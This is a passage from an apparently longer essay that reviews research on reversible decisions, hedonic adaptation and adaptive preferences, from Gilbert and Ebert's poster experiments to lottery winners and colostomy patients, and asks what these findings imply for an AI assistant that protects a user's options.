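Gilbert and Ebert see this preference as a forecasting error, since most students wanted the condition in which people liked their posters less. The error is understandable, because someone who expects to like the poster equally either way has good reason to choose the version with a free exchange. Gilbert and Ebert also accept that people may enjoy knowing they can change their minds, which would fit the evidence that people pay to stay in charge of a decision. A third of the students, however, preferred a choice they couldn't reverse.

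### How an open choice could spoil an outcome

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation starts with the idea that people try to change things they dislike, and revise their own view only when change looks impossible. They then dwell on the merits of what they have and excuse its faults, an ability Gilbert and Ebert call a "psychological immune system". For example, people look for someone else after a dull date, but are more likely to decide that a dull spouse has a good heart.

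A final choice starts this process immediately. A reversible choice delays it, because the person still has to look for faults in order to decide well. Gilbert and Ebert imagine two buyers of a tiny sports car. The one who can't return it enjoys feeling as if he were in a space capsule, while the one with a refund period spends it asking himself whether the car is too cramped, even if he ends up keeping it. People don't foresee this, so they pay extra for the option of a refund.

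Lottie Bullens and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam looked for these thoughts directly. In *Keeping one's options open* (2011), they found that ideas connected with a decision came to mind more readily while people could still change it. In a second experiment, people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory available for holding and using information briefly. They also felt more regret, which the reduction in working memory statistically accounted for. *Reversible decisions* (2013) reported three experiments on what people were thinking about. After a final choice, the good points of the chosen item and the bad points of the rejected one came to mind more easily, while after a reversible choice the opposite tended to be true.

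In the Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, one of the researchers describes buying ski boots at a resort so they could be exchanged, then spending the whole holiday wondering whether they were a little small. The skis, which came from a sale and couldn't be returned, seemed perfect.

*Spoilt for choice* (Hafner, White and Handley, 2012) links lower satisfaction with reversible choices to choice overload. In one experiment, people picked a drawing tool, used it and rated it. Those who expected to be able to reverse their choice had more thoughts about what might have been, which partly explained their lower satisfaction. These extra thoughts disappeared when the researchers kept people's minds busy with something else. In a companion experiment, people who chose from 24 tools were less satisfied than people who chose from six, again partly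 because of such thoughts, and keeping their minds busy reversed the pattern. Having many options and being able to reverse a choice may therefore both lower satisfaction by keeping the alternatives in mind.

One result from the photography course doesn't fit so neatly. Students who could swap said they had thought about their prints about as much as the others had, 5.45 against 5.25 on a nine-point scale. People may be unable to report such fleeting thoughts, or satisfaction may depend on whether they think about virtues or faults, as *Reversible decisions* suggests. The course had too few students to settle the question.

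### Paying to keep doors open

People may value an open option more than it is worth to them. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each click inside a room earned a few cents, with the amount varying at random. Players had 100 clicks, and switching rooms used one without earning anything. For some players, all three doors stayed open throughout. For others, a door shrank with each click made elsewhere and disappeared permanently after 15 such clicks in a row, but clicking on it before then restored it to full size.

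In the first experiment, with 157 players, all the rooms paid 3 cents per click on average, so the most profitable strategy was to pick one and stay there. Players whose doors shrank switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 for players whose doors stayed open. The players with shrinking doors gave up 14% of their possible earnings, and the others gave up 8%.

Some of that switching could have been sensible, since players had to find out what the rooms paid. So in a second experiment, with 105 players, Shin and Ariely told some of them that the three rooms paid the same on average and let others practise first. This reduced switching in general but did not significantly reduce the effect of the shrinking doors. Players with shrinking doors were also more likely to enter a room, click once and go straight back, using three clicks to learn almost nothing. In a third experiment,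 players lost 3 cents as well as a click each time they switched, and those with shrinking doors still switched more than twice as often as the others.

The fourth experiment tested why players kept doors from vanishing. Some of the 91 players could bring back a vanished door at any time for free, so they didn't need to keep doors open to preserve their flexibility. They still switched doors 10.4 times on average, closer to the 12.8 of players who lost doors permanently than to the 6.1 of players whose doors never shrank. Shin and Ariely conclude that players were mainly avoiding the unpleasantness of seeing an option disappear.

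How hard someone works to keep an option is therefore a poor guide to what it is worth to her. But the game doesn't show that having options is bad for people, because the players whose doors stayed open had at least as many options as the rest and, in the first experiment, kept more of their possible earnings. The threat of losing options cost the other players money. An assistant that kept a second flat on hold at no charge might likewise save the flat-hunter a series of anxious phone calls. If the fourth experiment is a guide, though, telling her that it could always get the flat back would calm her less than keeping the flat visibly available.

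### Small samples and one mixed repeat

The central results on satisfaction come from very few people. With 29 people split into two groups, the difference between the groups has to reach a *d* of about 0.76 to be statistically significant, and the poster result barely did. If the true effect were 0.4, an experiment of that size would detect it less than one time in five, and the estimate would then be at least 1.9 times the true effect. The p-values of 0.03 and 0.05 in the two main experiments are what we would expect from either a modest real effect and some luck, or no effect and selective publication.

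Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either experiment with a larger sample. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes the closest study, published in 2015 by the psychologist Rebecca Shiner. Shiner reused the poster procedure but first sorted students into maximisers and satisficers. Satisficers were more satisfied when their choice was final, as Gilbert and Ebert would predict, but maximisers were more satisfied when they could still exchange the poster.

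If this holds up, the average effect in any group depends on the mix of people in it and could be zero. The people who worry most about choosing well would also benefit from being able to reverse their choices. This is a little surprising, because someone who is always looking for the best poster should find it especially hard to stop comparing. As with choice overload, any difference between the two types needs a new test. In a follow-up, most of Shiner's students preferred the reversible version, especially maximisers, but some of the most extreme maximisers wanted a final decision to help them cope with their anxiety.

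Researchers have sometimes overstated the evidence. *Having second thoughts* (2013), a doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, noted that very few studies had compared reversible with irreversible decisions. Yet *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review by researchers who had run several of the main experiments, said that earlier research had "unequivocally" shown that reversible decisions lower satisfaction. Shiner's maximisers are a clear exception to that claim. The Leiden Psychology Blog went even further, advising readers to finalise decisions as quickly as possible and be happy.

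The experiments also used choices that people had little to gain by reversing. The posters were people's third and fourth favourites out of nine, and the prints were the two pictures that each student liked enough to develop. One photography student did swap, and Gilbert and Ebert left that student out of the analysis. This was reasonable, since they wanted to know how people feel about an outcome they keep, but it removed the only person who had used the option. Researchers have also compared patients with reversible and permanent conditions, but the experiments on choice involve only things like posters, prints and drawing tools.

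### Does choosing change what people like?

Gilbert and Ebert's explanation relies on an older idea, that people come to like a thing more because they chose it. The usual evidence comes from *free-choice* experiments, in which people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall.

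In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed that this can happen even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose a woman's liking is always 7 for poster X and 5 for poster Y, but any rating she gives may be a point too high or too low. She first rates both posters 6, so the researcher treats them as tied. She then chooses X, which she has preferred all along. Her next ratings average 7 for X and 5 for Y, so the gap seems to have grown by two points, even though her choice only revealed a preference she already had. Chen and Risen also had people rate the items twice before choosing and found that the ratings spread apart in the same way, which a later choice could not have caused.

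This flaw can't explain Gilbert and Ebert's poster result. Both groups of students made a choice, and chance decided afterwards which of them could exchange the poster, so any false growth in liking should have been about equal in the two groups. The flaw could more easily explain the photography result. If students whose choice was final chose more carefully, their choices would have revealed more about what they already liked, and their preference would have seemed to grow more even if it didn't change after they chose.

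Other researchers replied to Chen and Risen with experiments that avoid the flaw. Tali Sharot and colleagues, for example, led people to believe they had picked one of two hidden holiday destinations. This supposed choice could not have revealed their tastes, yet people afterwards gave a higher rating to the destination they thought they had picked. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments without the flaw and found that choosing raised liking, with an average *d* of about 0.4.

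*Does choice change preferences?* reports a stricter test, a large preregistered online experiment with real money at stake. The experiment in effect randomised which options people chose at first, then checked whether they picked those options more often later. It found no evidence that they did. But the options were lotteries with stated chances and prizes, which leave little room for reinterpretation, whereas someone can learn to see a small kitchen as cosy. So choosing may still change how people feel about things with many qualities, such as a home.

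These results also suggest that Gilbert and Ebert's figures are too high. If choosing something raises liking by about 0.4, it would be odd for making the choice final to add another 0.8. A smaller true effect seems more likely, although the difference could be that large if keeping a choice open lowers liking, as *Reversible decisions* implies.

The other support for the mechanism is the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, according to which people feel uncomfortable when their actions and attitudes conflict, and change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. For example, someone who chose a flat with a small kitchen would feel this conflict and could relieve it by deciding that small kitchens are cosy. In a classic test of the theory, people write an essay arguing against their own view. Those who feel free to refuse should shift their attitude more, because they can't tell themselves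 they had no choice.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated this test on a large scale and concluded that the results cast doubt on whether it provides robust evidence for dissonance. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers in 39 laboratories recruited 4,898 people, and that attitudes did not differ significantly between those who felt freer to refuse and those who felt less free. People who wrote an essay against their own view did move towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote a neutral essay, but how much choice they had over writing it made no detectable difference.

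Critics objected that people in the low-choice group had still felt moderately free, so the two groups may have been too alike. Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier studies reported the effect even though their low-choice groups had felt freer than this one. They don't claim to have refuted the theory, since they tested only one method of studying it, but they do show that the older evidence was weak. The 1983 experiments they based their design on each had 30 participants split into three groups, and none of the roughly 100 earlier studies they list was preregistered.

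The essay test didn't involve reversible decisions, so it doesn't show whether a break clause makes a tenant like her flat less. It is indirectly relevant because *Reversible decisions* uses dissonance theory to explain its results. Gilbert and Ebert were more cautious, pointing out that the theory could explain either outcome of their experiments. A final choice should be easier to justify because it is more certain, but a choice that someone could have reversed and didn't should also be easier to justify, because they have in a sense made it twice. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect one outcome over the other.

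In a related study, *Washing Away Postdecisional Dissonance*, Lee and Schwarz (2010) reported that people who washed their hands after a choice no longer felt the need to justify it. This finding also failed to replicate when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018. The failure is stronger evidence against the effect of hand-washing than against the idea that people justify their choices.

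### A coin toss and a new job

Choosing a poster is very different from the decisions that people most want to be able to reverse. The economist Steven Levitt studied some of those decisions by setting up a website that tossed a virtual coin more than 20,000 times for people who couldn't make up their minds. His 2021 paper reported that among people facing important decisions, such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship, those whose toss came up for making a change were more likely to make one. Six months later, they were happier and more satisfied with their decision than those whose toss came up for carrying on as before.

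Because the coin toss was random, the two groups should have been alike at the start, which isn't true of people who quit their jobs and people who don't. But everyone in the study was torn enough to use a coin toss, so the result is weak evidence about people who are content where they are. Levitt also relied on follow-up surveys, and people whose change had gone well may have been more willing to answer.

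After six months, those who stayed still hadn't caught up with those who left, as they should have if people quickly made the best of whatever they had. One explanation is that many people were in jobs or relationships that were bad for them, and leaving led to something better. Another is that leaving may have let people stop deliberating, since someone who stays in a job can still resign next month, but someone who has resigned usually can't go back. The second explanation would support Gilbert and Ebert. Levitt varied whether people changed, not whether they could change back, so his study can't separate the two. Either way, people could benefit from leaving only because they were free to leave.

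### What a break clause does for a tenant

A right to reverse a decision can affect how much a person likes what she chose, how good an outcome she gets, and how well she is protected against a bad mistake. The experiments with prints and posters measured only how much people liked what they chose.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the flat suits the woman and is worth 7 out of 10 to her. There is a 20% chance that it turns out badly, perhaps because a neighbour plays the drums at night, and is worth 2. With the break clause, she would leave a bad flat for one worth 6 after subtracting the cost of the move. With the binding lease, she has to stay, but being bound helps her settle in, so she likes the flat half a point more, whether it is good or bad. The quality figures in the table exclude that half-point.

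| | Binding lease | Break clause |
|---|---|---|
| Her liking for the flat if it suits her | 7.5 | 7 |
| Average quality of the home she ends up in | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Quality of her home if the flat turns out badly | 2 | 6 |

Four times out of five, she never uses the clause, and having it makes her like her flat slightly less. Researchers who ran an experiment with only contented tenants would conclude that break clauses make people less happy. But even with the half-point added, the binding lease averages 6.5, compared with 6.8 for the lease with a break clause. With these figures, the clause is the better choice whenever the chance of a bad flat is above 12.5%. Gilbert and Ebert make the same exception, saying that when people have to choose a home, a job or a spouse without knowing much about it, being able to change may well leave them more satisfied in the end.

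The result depends on how much more she likes her home when the choice is final. The two leases tie if finality adds 0.8 points, which is a *d* of 0.4 if the standard deviation is 2, as in the first section's example. If finality increased liking for homes as much as it did for posters, it would add 1.6 points, and the binding lease would score 7.6 against 6.8. Existing experiments can't rule that out, but none has shown that an effect measured after 15 minutes, or even 11 days, would last through a three-year tenancy. Someone who thinks welfare consists of objective goods may not count the extra liking, which would strengthen the case for the clause.

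The figures also depend on the woman leaving a bad flat. The Leiden Psychology Blog notes that people tend not to change their minds even when they aren't entirely satisfied, probably because giving up what they already have feels like a loss. Levitt's results suggest that people facing big decisions are also too slow to make a change. If she would leave a bad flat only half the time, the break clause is worth 6.4 to her on average, slightly less than the binding lease. She would have to leave at least five times in eight for the clause to be worth having, so a tenant who knows that she always puts off moving has some reason to sign the binding lease.

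## Do people adapt to outcomes they cannot change, and does that make them better off?

If the tenant with the binding lease comes to like a flat she disliked at first, being unable to leave will have caused her some bad months and little other harm. If people generally adapt like this, the case for protecting options is much weaker, because losing almost any option might do them little lasting harm.

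### Twenty-two lottery winners

The belief that people get used to anything comes largely from a 1978 paper by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people from the same neighbourhoods, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the neighbours rated theirs at 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The accident victims averaged 2.96, which surprised many readers because it was above the middle of the scale, but it was still well below the neighbours' average.

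*Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a draft textbook chapter by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on Replication Index, describes how an influential 1984 review misreported a study of lottery winners and paralyzed accident victims. The review said that quadriplegics were no less happy than other people, which the study hadn't found. According to the chapter, nobody has replicated the study. Its design also couldn't have shown adaptation, because the researchers spoke to each person only once. The lottery winners might have become much happier and then returned to their earlier level, or they might never have become happier.

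The result fitted the *hedonic treadmill*, a theory that Brickman and Donald Campbell had proposed in 1971. They thought that people judge their lives against what they are used to. A windfall feels good until it becomes normal, so lasting happiness would take an endless supply of improvements. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, point out that on this theory no policy could make a population happier for long. Nor could an AI that widened people's options.

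### Following people for years

A proper test requires measurements from before and after an event. *Panel studies* provide them by asking the same people the same questions every year, as a large German panel has done since 1984. Among thousands of participants, some will lose a job or a spouse between one survey and the next.

The psychologist Richard Lucas reviewed the early research on adaptation in *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (2007). The Association for Psychological Science summarises his review in *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. The table combines the results he reviewed with later ones.

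| Event | How far life satisfaction returns to its earlier level | Over what time |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Fully | About two years |
| Death of a spouse | Mostly | About seven years |
| Divorce | Fully in some reviews, not in others | A few years |
| Unemployment | Little without a new job, mostly or fully with one | Stays low until the person finds work |
| Disability | Between hardly at all and about half | No full return within five to seven years |
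| Large lottery prize | The gain doesn't fade | 5 to 22 years after the win |
| A prefabricated house in place of a shack | Fully | About 28 months |

The lottery result comes from a 2016 survey of 3,334 Swedish lottery players by the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, described in the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. Just over 400 of the players had won at least 1.5 million kronor (roughly $230,000), which gave the economists many more winners than Brickman had. These winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the difference remained more than a decade after the win. They also rated themselves slightly happier, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

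Luck decides who wins a lottery, so this is much stronger evidence about causes than a comparison of rich and poor people. It also bears directly on optionality, because money is about the most general way to give someone more options. The winners' extra satisfaction was mostly with their finances, and their feelings about their health, friends and family did not detectably change. Many had used the money to work fewer hours.

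The evidence on unemployment is harder to interpret. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied, then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their earlier level even after finding new work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as strongly the next time, although we would expect a weaker reaction if people get used to unemployment. According to Replication Index, a 2014 analysis with better controls did not find the lasting drop, and the later evidence suggests that satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and largely recovers once they have a job and an income again.

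People who recover from unemployment by finding a new job have used another option rather than adapted to being unemployed. Finding a new partner may similarly explain part of the recovery after divorce. In German data reported by Replication Index, people who had a partner in all three surveys over eight years averaged 7.27 out of 10 for life satisfaction, while people without a partner in all three averaged 6.70. People who started out with a partner but were alone in the last two surveys averaged 6.71, and people who found a partner only by the last survey averaged 7.31. This doesn't prove that partners make the difference, because different kinds of people may end up alone, but the scores match people's current circumstances better than their earlier ones. The average recovery after divorce is therefore a poor guide to how well someone who can't find another partner will recover.

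### How much do people recover from disability?

A permanent disability is closer to an irreversible outcome. Lucas followed 679 Germans for about seven years on either side of its onset, and 272 British people for a somewhat shorter time. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and then recovered very little. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated a larger recovery of about 30% to 50% of the initial loss, depending on how severe the disability is. In neither study did people generally return to their earlier level of satisfaction.

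Many people in Lucas's samples were older and in declining health, as Replication Index notes. A person whose satisfaction holds steady while her condition worsens every year may be adapting a good deal, even if the figures don't show it. A young person who loses a leg and gets a good prosthesis could do much better than these averages. Results differ widely even for a single kind of injury. *Life Satisfaction After Burn Injury*, a review of burn studies, includes one group of patients who returned to their earlier level after 18 months and another who still had not after 20 years. In one study, patients whose skin remained sensitive to temperature did not fully recover, while those without this problem did. Perhaps it is hard to get used to an injury when you keep noticing it.

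People without disabilities tend to overestimate how unhappy disabled people are, probably because they think about what they would lose and forget the many parts of life that would stay the same. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2012) found a different mistake among people with new disabilities, who expected their wellbeing to improve significantly but then reported little improvement. So if an assistant asked a user how well she would cope with a permanent loss, her answer would probably be too pessimistic if she were healthy and might be too optimistic if the loss had just happened.

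### Recovery compared with what?

These studies usually measure recovery against life satisfaction before the event, which can mislead. *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors* found that life satisfaction was already low for years before people divorced, lost a spouse or became unemployed. A researcher who uses the last year of a failing marriage as the baseline will therefore find a quicker recovery than one who uses life satisfaction five years before the divorce.

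Comparing people's satisfaction before and after an event can also mislead, because their satisfaction might have changed without it. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a study that compared newlyweds with similar people who stayed single. The newlyweds' satisfaction fell back to where it had been before the wedding, which earlier researchers had interpreted as complete adaptation. But the single people's satisfaction fell over the same years, so the married people remained more satisfied. Marriage seems to have had a lasting benefit that the before-and-after comparison didn't show.

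The same mistake can hide a lasting harm. If the trapped tenant's satisfaction returns to 7 after two years, she seems to have lost nothing. But if her new job and new friends would have raised it to 8 in a better flat, she is still a point worse off.

Life events also cluster, since people often move in together, marry and have children within a few years. Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues (2025), in *Life Events and Life Satisfaction*, tried to separate the effects of these events using German data on 40,121 people and 41,402 events. Their preferred analysis adjusts for earlier events but not later ones, because a later event may be part of how the first one affects people. For example, a divorce can lower life satisfaction partly by leading to a move. They found that new partners, cohabitation, marriage and childbirth raised life satisfaction, while separation, unemployment and the death of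 a partner or child lowered it.

### Permanent and reversible colostomies

Most of these events change many things at once, so studies of them can't isolate the effect of knowing that something is permanent. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) came closer by following patients who had recently had a colostomy or ileostomy, operations that bring part of the bowel out through the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can later reverse some of these operations but not others. Anatomy mostly determines which kind a patient gets, so the two groups live with much the same disability and differ mainly in whether it is permanent.

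The researchers surveyed 71 patients, 41 with a reversible operation and 30 with a permanent one. The patients rated their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. A week after leaving hospital, the two groups gave similar ratings. Six months later, the average rating had risen from 5.57 to 6.89 among patients with a permanent operation and fallen from 5.80 to 5.29 among those with a reversible one. A separate scale of life satisfaction showed the same pattern. Symptoms can't easily explain the difference, because they were similar in both groups and bothered both groups more as time went on.

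Smith and colleagues suggest that hope made it harder to adapt. Accepting a loss is painful and takes effort, so people put it off if the loss may not be permanent. The prospect of a normal body also keeps them aware of what is wrong with the present one. Gilbert and Ebert gave the same explanation for why students liked posters less when they could exchange them.

Only 19 permanent and 14 reversible patients were still giving usable ratings at six months. The permanent patients had gained 1.57 points on the ladder and the reversible patients had lost 0.21, a difference of 1.78. The researchers' test implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.4, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Cancer was also the reason for the operation in 18 of the 30 permanent patients but only seven of the 41 reversible ones, and someone who is alive six months after cancer surgery may feel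 relieved for reasons unrelated to permanence. Smith and colleagues adjusted for cancer statistically, which helps but can't make up for the lack of random assignment.

By the six-month survey, 13 patients reported that surgeons had already reversed their colostomies, and the researchers left out their later ratings. That was right for a study of life with a colostomy, but judging whether the chance of a reversal is worth having requires counting the people who got one. These 13 would have had to average about 8.6 to bring the reversible group's average up to 6.89, so including them would probably have narrowed the gap at six months without closing it. But patients with a successful reversal have normal bowel function for the rest of their lives, so a six-month survey covers much of the hardship of waiting and very little of the benefit. Smith and colleagues themselves don't recommend permanent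 operations where reversible ones are possible.

### Coming round to a certain restriction

Two lines of research made opposite predictions about how people respond to restrictions. In studies of *rationalisation*, people come to see a restriction's good side, while in studies of *reactance*, they resent it and want the forbidden thing more. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) suspected that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and resist it when it might not take effect.

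In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits. Another read that it would do so if most officials voted for the plan, which they probably would. A control group read nothing more. Compared with the control group, students told that the change was certain viewed it more favourably, and those told that it was only likely viewed it less favourably. Both effects came from frequent drivers. Students who rarely drove had little at stake, and their attitudes hardly changed.

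The second experiment checked whether readers had simply taken certainty as a sign of a good policy. In it, 258 Americans received information about using a phone while driving and a ban on it planned for either the United States or India. Americans who expected a certain ban at home said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who expected a ban that might fail said it mattered more, whether the chance of failure was small or considerable. A ban planned for India made no significant difference, although it should have had much the same effect if people were only inferring that the policy was sensible.

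The first experiment had only about 25 people in each group, and its two main comparisons had p-values of 0.04 and 0.06. In both experiments, participants gave their opinions immediately after reading about a policy, not after living under one. Laurin later published field studies of real restrictions. In one of them, San Francisco residents viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favorably just after it took effect than just before. This supports the general idea, but it comes from the same lead researcher and doesn't repeat the original experiments.

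Certainty probably doesn't fully explain why people accept restrictions. In *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), Laurin, Kay and others found that people also reacted favourably when nothing drew their attention to how a policy restricted them, or when they were too mentally busy to think about it. In those cases, people may have accepted the restrictions more because they hadn't noticed the limits than because they had come to terms with them. The participants also rated how they felt about a speed limit or a phone ban, but nobody asked whether they were happier.

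### Feeling better or answering differently

Higher ratings after a loss don't necessarily mean that a person feels better. Luhmann and Intelisano discuss a distinction between *desensitisation*, which is a weaker response to the thing itself, and a shift in the standard people compare it with. A tenant on a noisy street might stop hearing the traffic, or she might hear it as clearly as ever but no longer expect a home to be quiet. Her rating could rise by the same amount in either case.

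The ladder in the colostomy study is especially open to the second interpretation, because its top rung stands for the best life possible for that patient. Suppose a permanent patient's life is exactly as good in the sixth month as in the first week, but the best life she can now picture is 19% less good than the one she pictured then. Her rating would rise from 5.57 to 5.57 / 0.81, or about 6.9, which is the entire rise that Smith and colleagues found. A patient who expects a reversal has no reason to lower her idea of the best possible life, so her rating would stay the same. The gap between the groups could therefore arise without any difference in how they felt.

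Whether this counts as an error depends on what the rating is for. Someone who has accepted having fewer possibilities may really be closer to the life she wants, but her rating then isn't evidence that her days have become more pleasant.

Researchers can get around this problem by asking people about their mood as they go about their day. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues gave handheld devices to 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 similar healthy people, and prompted them to report their mood many times over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's. This makes it unlikely that adaptation comes entirely from people changing their idea of the best possible life, although they might also use a word like "pleasant" differently after a year on dialysis. The study also compared the patients with other people rather than with themselves before they fell ill.

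People may still care about what they lost even if their moods recover completely. George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel, who both worked on the colostomy study, pointed out in 2008 that people with colostomies report good moods but also say they would give up some of their remaining years to live without one. That would be a bad trade if happiness were all they wanted.

A gain can leave people more satisfied with what they gained without a lasting rise in their overall life satisfaction. In a randomised experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, very poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shacks of cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their quality of life rose, then fell back completely within about 28 months, but they stayed much more satisfied with their housing. German movers also remained more satisfied with their homes than before the move, while their overall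 life satisfaction hardly changed.

When people rate their whole lives, they may think of their work, health and relationships and forget the things that have faded into the background. Replication Index prefers this explanation to the conclusion that housing matters little to wellbeing. If it is right, a flat could keep making the woman's life better after it had stopped affecting how she rated her life as a whole. But the explanation also makes it hard to say what evidence would show that people had truly adapted to a better home. An hour-by-hour record of their moods would help, since it doesn't depend on what comes to mind when they sum up their lives.

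Lindqvist, who studied the lottery winners, thinks that happiness ratings mostly reflect how people feel at the moment, while satisfaction depends more on having what they think they can demand of life. If he is right, the winners mainly came to judge that their lives met those demands better, and their day-to-day feelings improved slightly at most.

### Sour grapes

The trapped tenant from the first section had also stopped wanting a garden. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this kind of change with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping him away from them frustrates none of his desires. Elster saw this as a serious problem for theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, because a society could do well by that standard if its members learned to want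 very little.

Elster didn't object to every change of this kind. A fox who tastes the grapes and dislikes them has learned something, and one who deliberately trains himself not to want what he can't have, as the Stoics advised, has made a choice about his own character. An adaptive preference in his sense forms without the person noticing, because an option is closed, and it tends to disappear if the option opens again.

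This suggests a test for the tenant. If rents fell and she immediately started looking at flats with gardens, her indifference was probably sour grapes. If she had spent two years helping a friend with an allotment and discovered that she hates weeding, lower rents would not change her mind. But the test requires reopening the option. While the garden stays out of reach, the two cases can look the same to an observer and even to her.

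Amartya Sen worried about people who have been deprived for so long that they never complain. A landless labourer or a housewife under her husband's control may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. He cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows in that society generally had less food and care than widowers, so they were unlikely to have been so much healthier. Many had probably come to see poor health as normal.

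Martha Nussbaum gives a similar example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma, a woman in Kerala, carried bricks at a kiln for many years. Men got higher wages and the chance of promotion, but she didn't protest, because she accepted that as how things were. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure certain basic capabilities whether or not people ask for them. People would be free not to use them, so on her view what wrongs people is losing the option. Her argument therefore supports preserving the options on her list, but not adding another flat to a choice of 200.

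### Taking people at their word

It is easy to use these arguments as an excuse for ignoring what people say. Nussbaum accepts that much adjustment is healthy. Children who want to fly like birds eventually give up the idea, and are probably better off for it. The philosopher Donald Bruckner (2009) goes further and argues that a preference with an adaptive origin can still be a good guide to action if the person endorses it on reflection. Nearly all our preferences depend partly on what was available to us, including our taste in food and often our choice of spouse.

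The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raised a sharper objection in the same year. When disabled people say they are content, critics sometimes dismiss this as an adaptive preference, but they don't dismiss the contentment of people who have adjusted to being short or male. They single out disability because they already assume it makes life worse, which is what disabled people's testimony puts in doubt.

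Some of the evidence supports Barnes. Kathleen Bogart reported in 2014 that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who had acquired one later. The number of years since onset mattered less, and people who had lived with an acquired disability for decades had not caught up. If people simply got used to disability with time, those decades should have helped. Replication Index suggests that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, so they have no earlier ideal to give up. That makes them less like the fox, who wanted the grapes before he disparaged them. Sen could reply that the widows he wrote about had also grown up expecting little, so a lifelong outlook doesn't prove that someone is well off.

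Research on spinal cord injuries gives another reason to trust people's ratings of their own lives. How much of the body is paralysed doesn't predict life satisfaction, but having enough money and feeling healthy do. If people with these injuries had merely lowered their standards to fit their circumstances, being poor shouldn't reduce their satisfaction either. Their ratings seem to reflect some real differences in their lives and not others, which is evidence of what matters to them.

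Serene Khader, who writes about women in development projects, argues that women who seem to accept deprivation have often made the best bargain open to them and would take a better one if it came along. She would therefore treat a suspicious preference as a reason to talk with the women before anyone overrules it. For an AI assistant, that might mean asking the tenant what she would look for if rents were lower, rather than assuming that she secretly wants a garden or that she never will.

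### Did closing the option do any harm?

Even full adaptation takes time. If losing a spouse lowers a person's satisfaction by one point and the loss fades steadily over seven years, the total loss is the same as losing half a point for all seven years. Some people also never recover, even when average satisfaction returns to normal. The German study of divorce, bereavement and unemployment found that people's responses differed widely and varied continuously around the average rather than falling into distinct groups.

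If the tenant has fully recovered, though, and we ignore the bad months, the argument from adaptation is strongest if welfare is pleasure. Even then, it needs evidence about mood, which studies of life satisfaction mostly don't provide.

If welfare is the fulfilment of present desires, the tenant lost nothing when she stopped wanting a garden, and the same is true of Jayamma and her wages. Most defenders of desire-based accounts avoid this conclusion by counting the desires a person would have if she were well informed and free to consider alternatives. But finding out what the tenant would want under those conditions is at least as hard as finding out what she wants now, and researchers turned to optionality because finding that out was already a problem.

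A list of objective goods could plausibly include the freedom to leave a bad home, but probably not a garden. Barnes's objection applies fully to such a list, because whoever writes it has to justify it to people who say they are doing fine without something on it.

### Gains fade too

Anyone who argues that adaptation makes lost options matter less must say the same of added options. If the tenant will get used to a bad flat, she will also get used to a good one, so an assistant that searches 200 listings for the perfect home gives her only a short-lived pleasure. Suppose a better flat raises her life satisfaction by one point at first. If the gain lasted, it would add up to ten point-years over ten years. If it faded steadily to nothing over 28 months, as the housing experiment suggests it might, it would add up to only 1.2 point-years.

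Losses may fade less. If she lost one point and recovered 40% of it over three years, in line with Oswald and Powdthavee's estimates for disability, the loss would add up to 6.6 over the same ten years. Housing and disability are too different for the exact comparison to carry much weight, but Luhmann and Intelisano also conclude that adaptation is least dependable after negative events. If that holds generally, preventing the loss of an important option does more lasting good than adding another of similar size, which favours an AI that protects options over one that maximises them. The main evidence against this is that Swedish lottery winners' gain in satisfaction showed no sign of fading.

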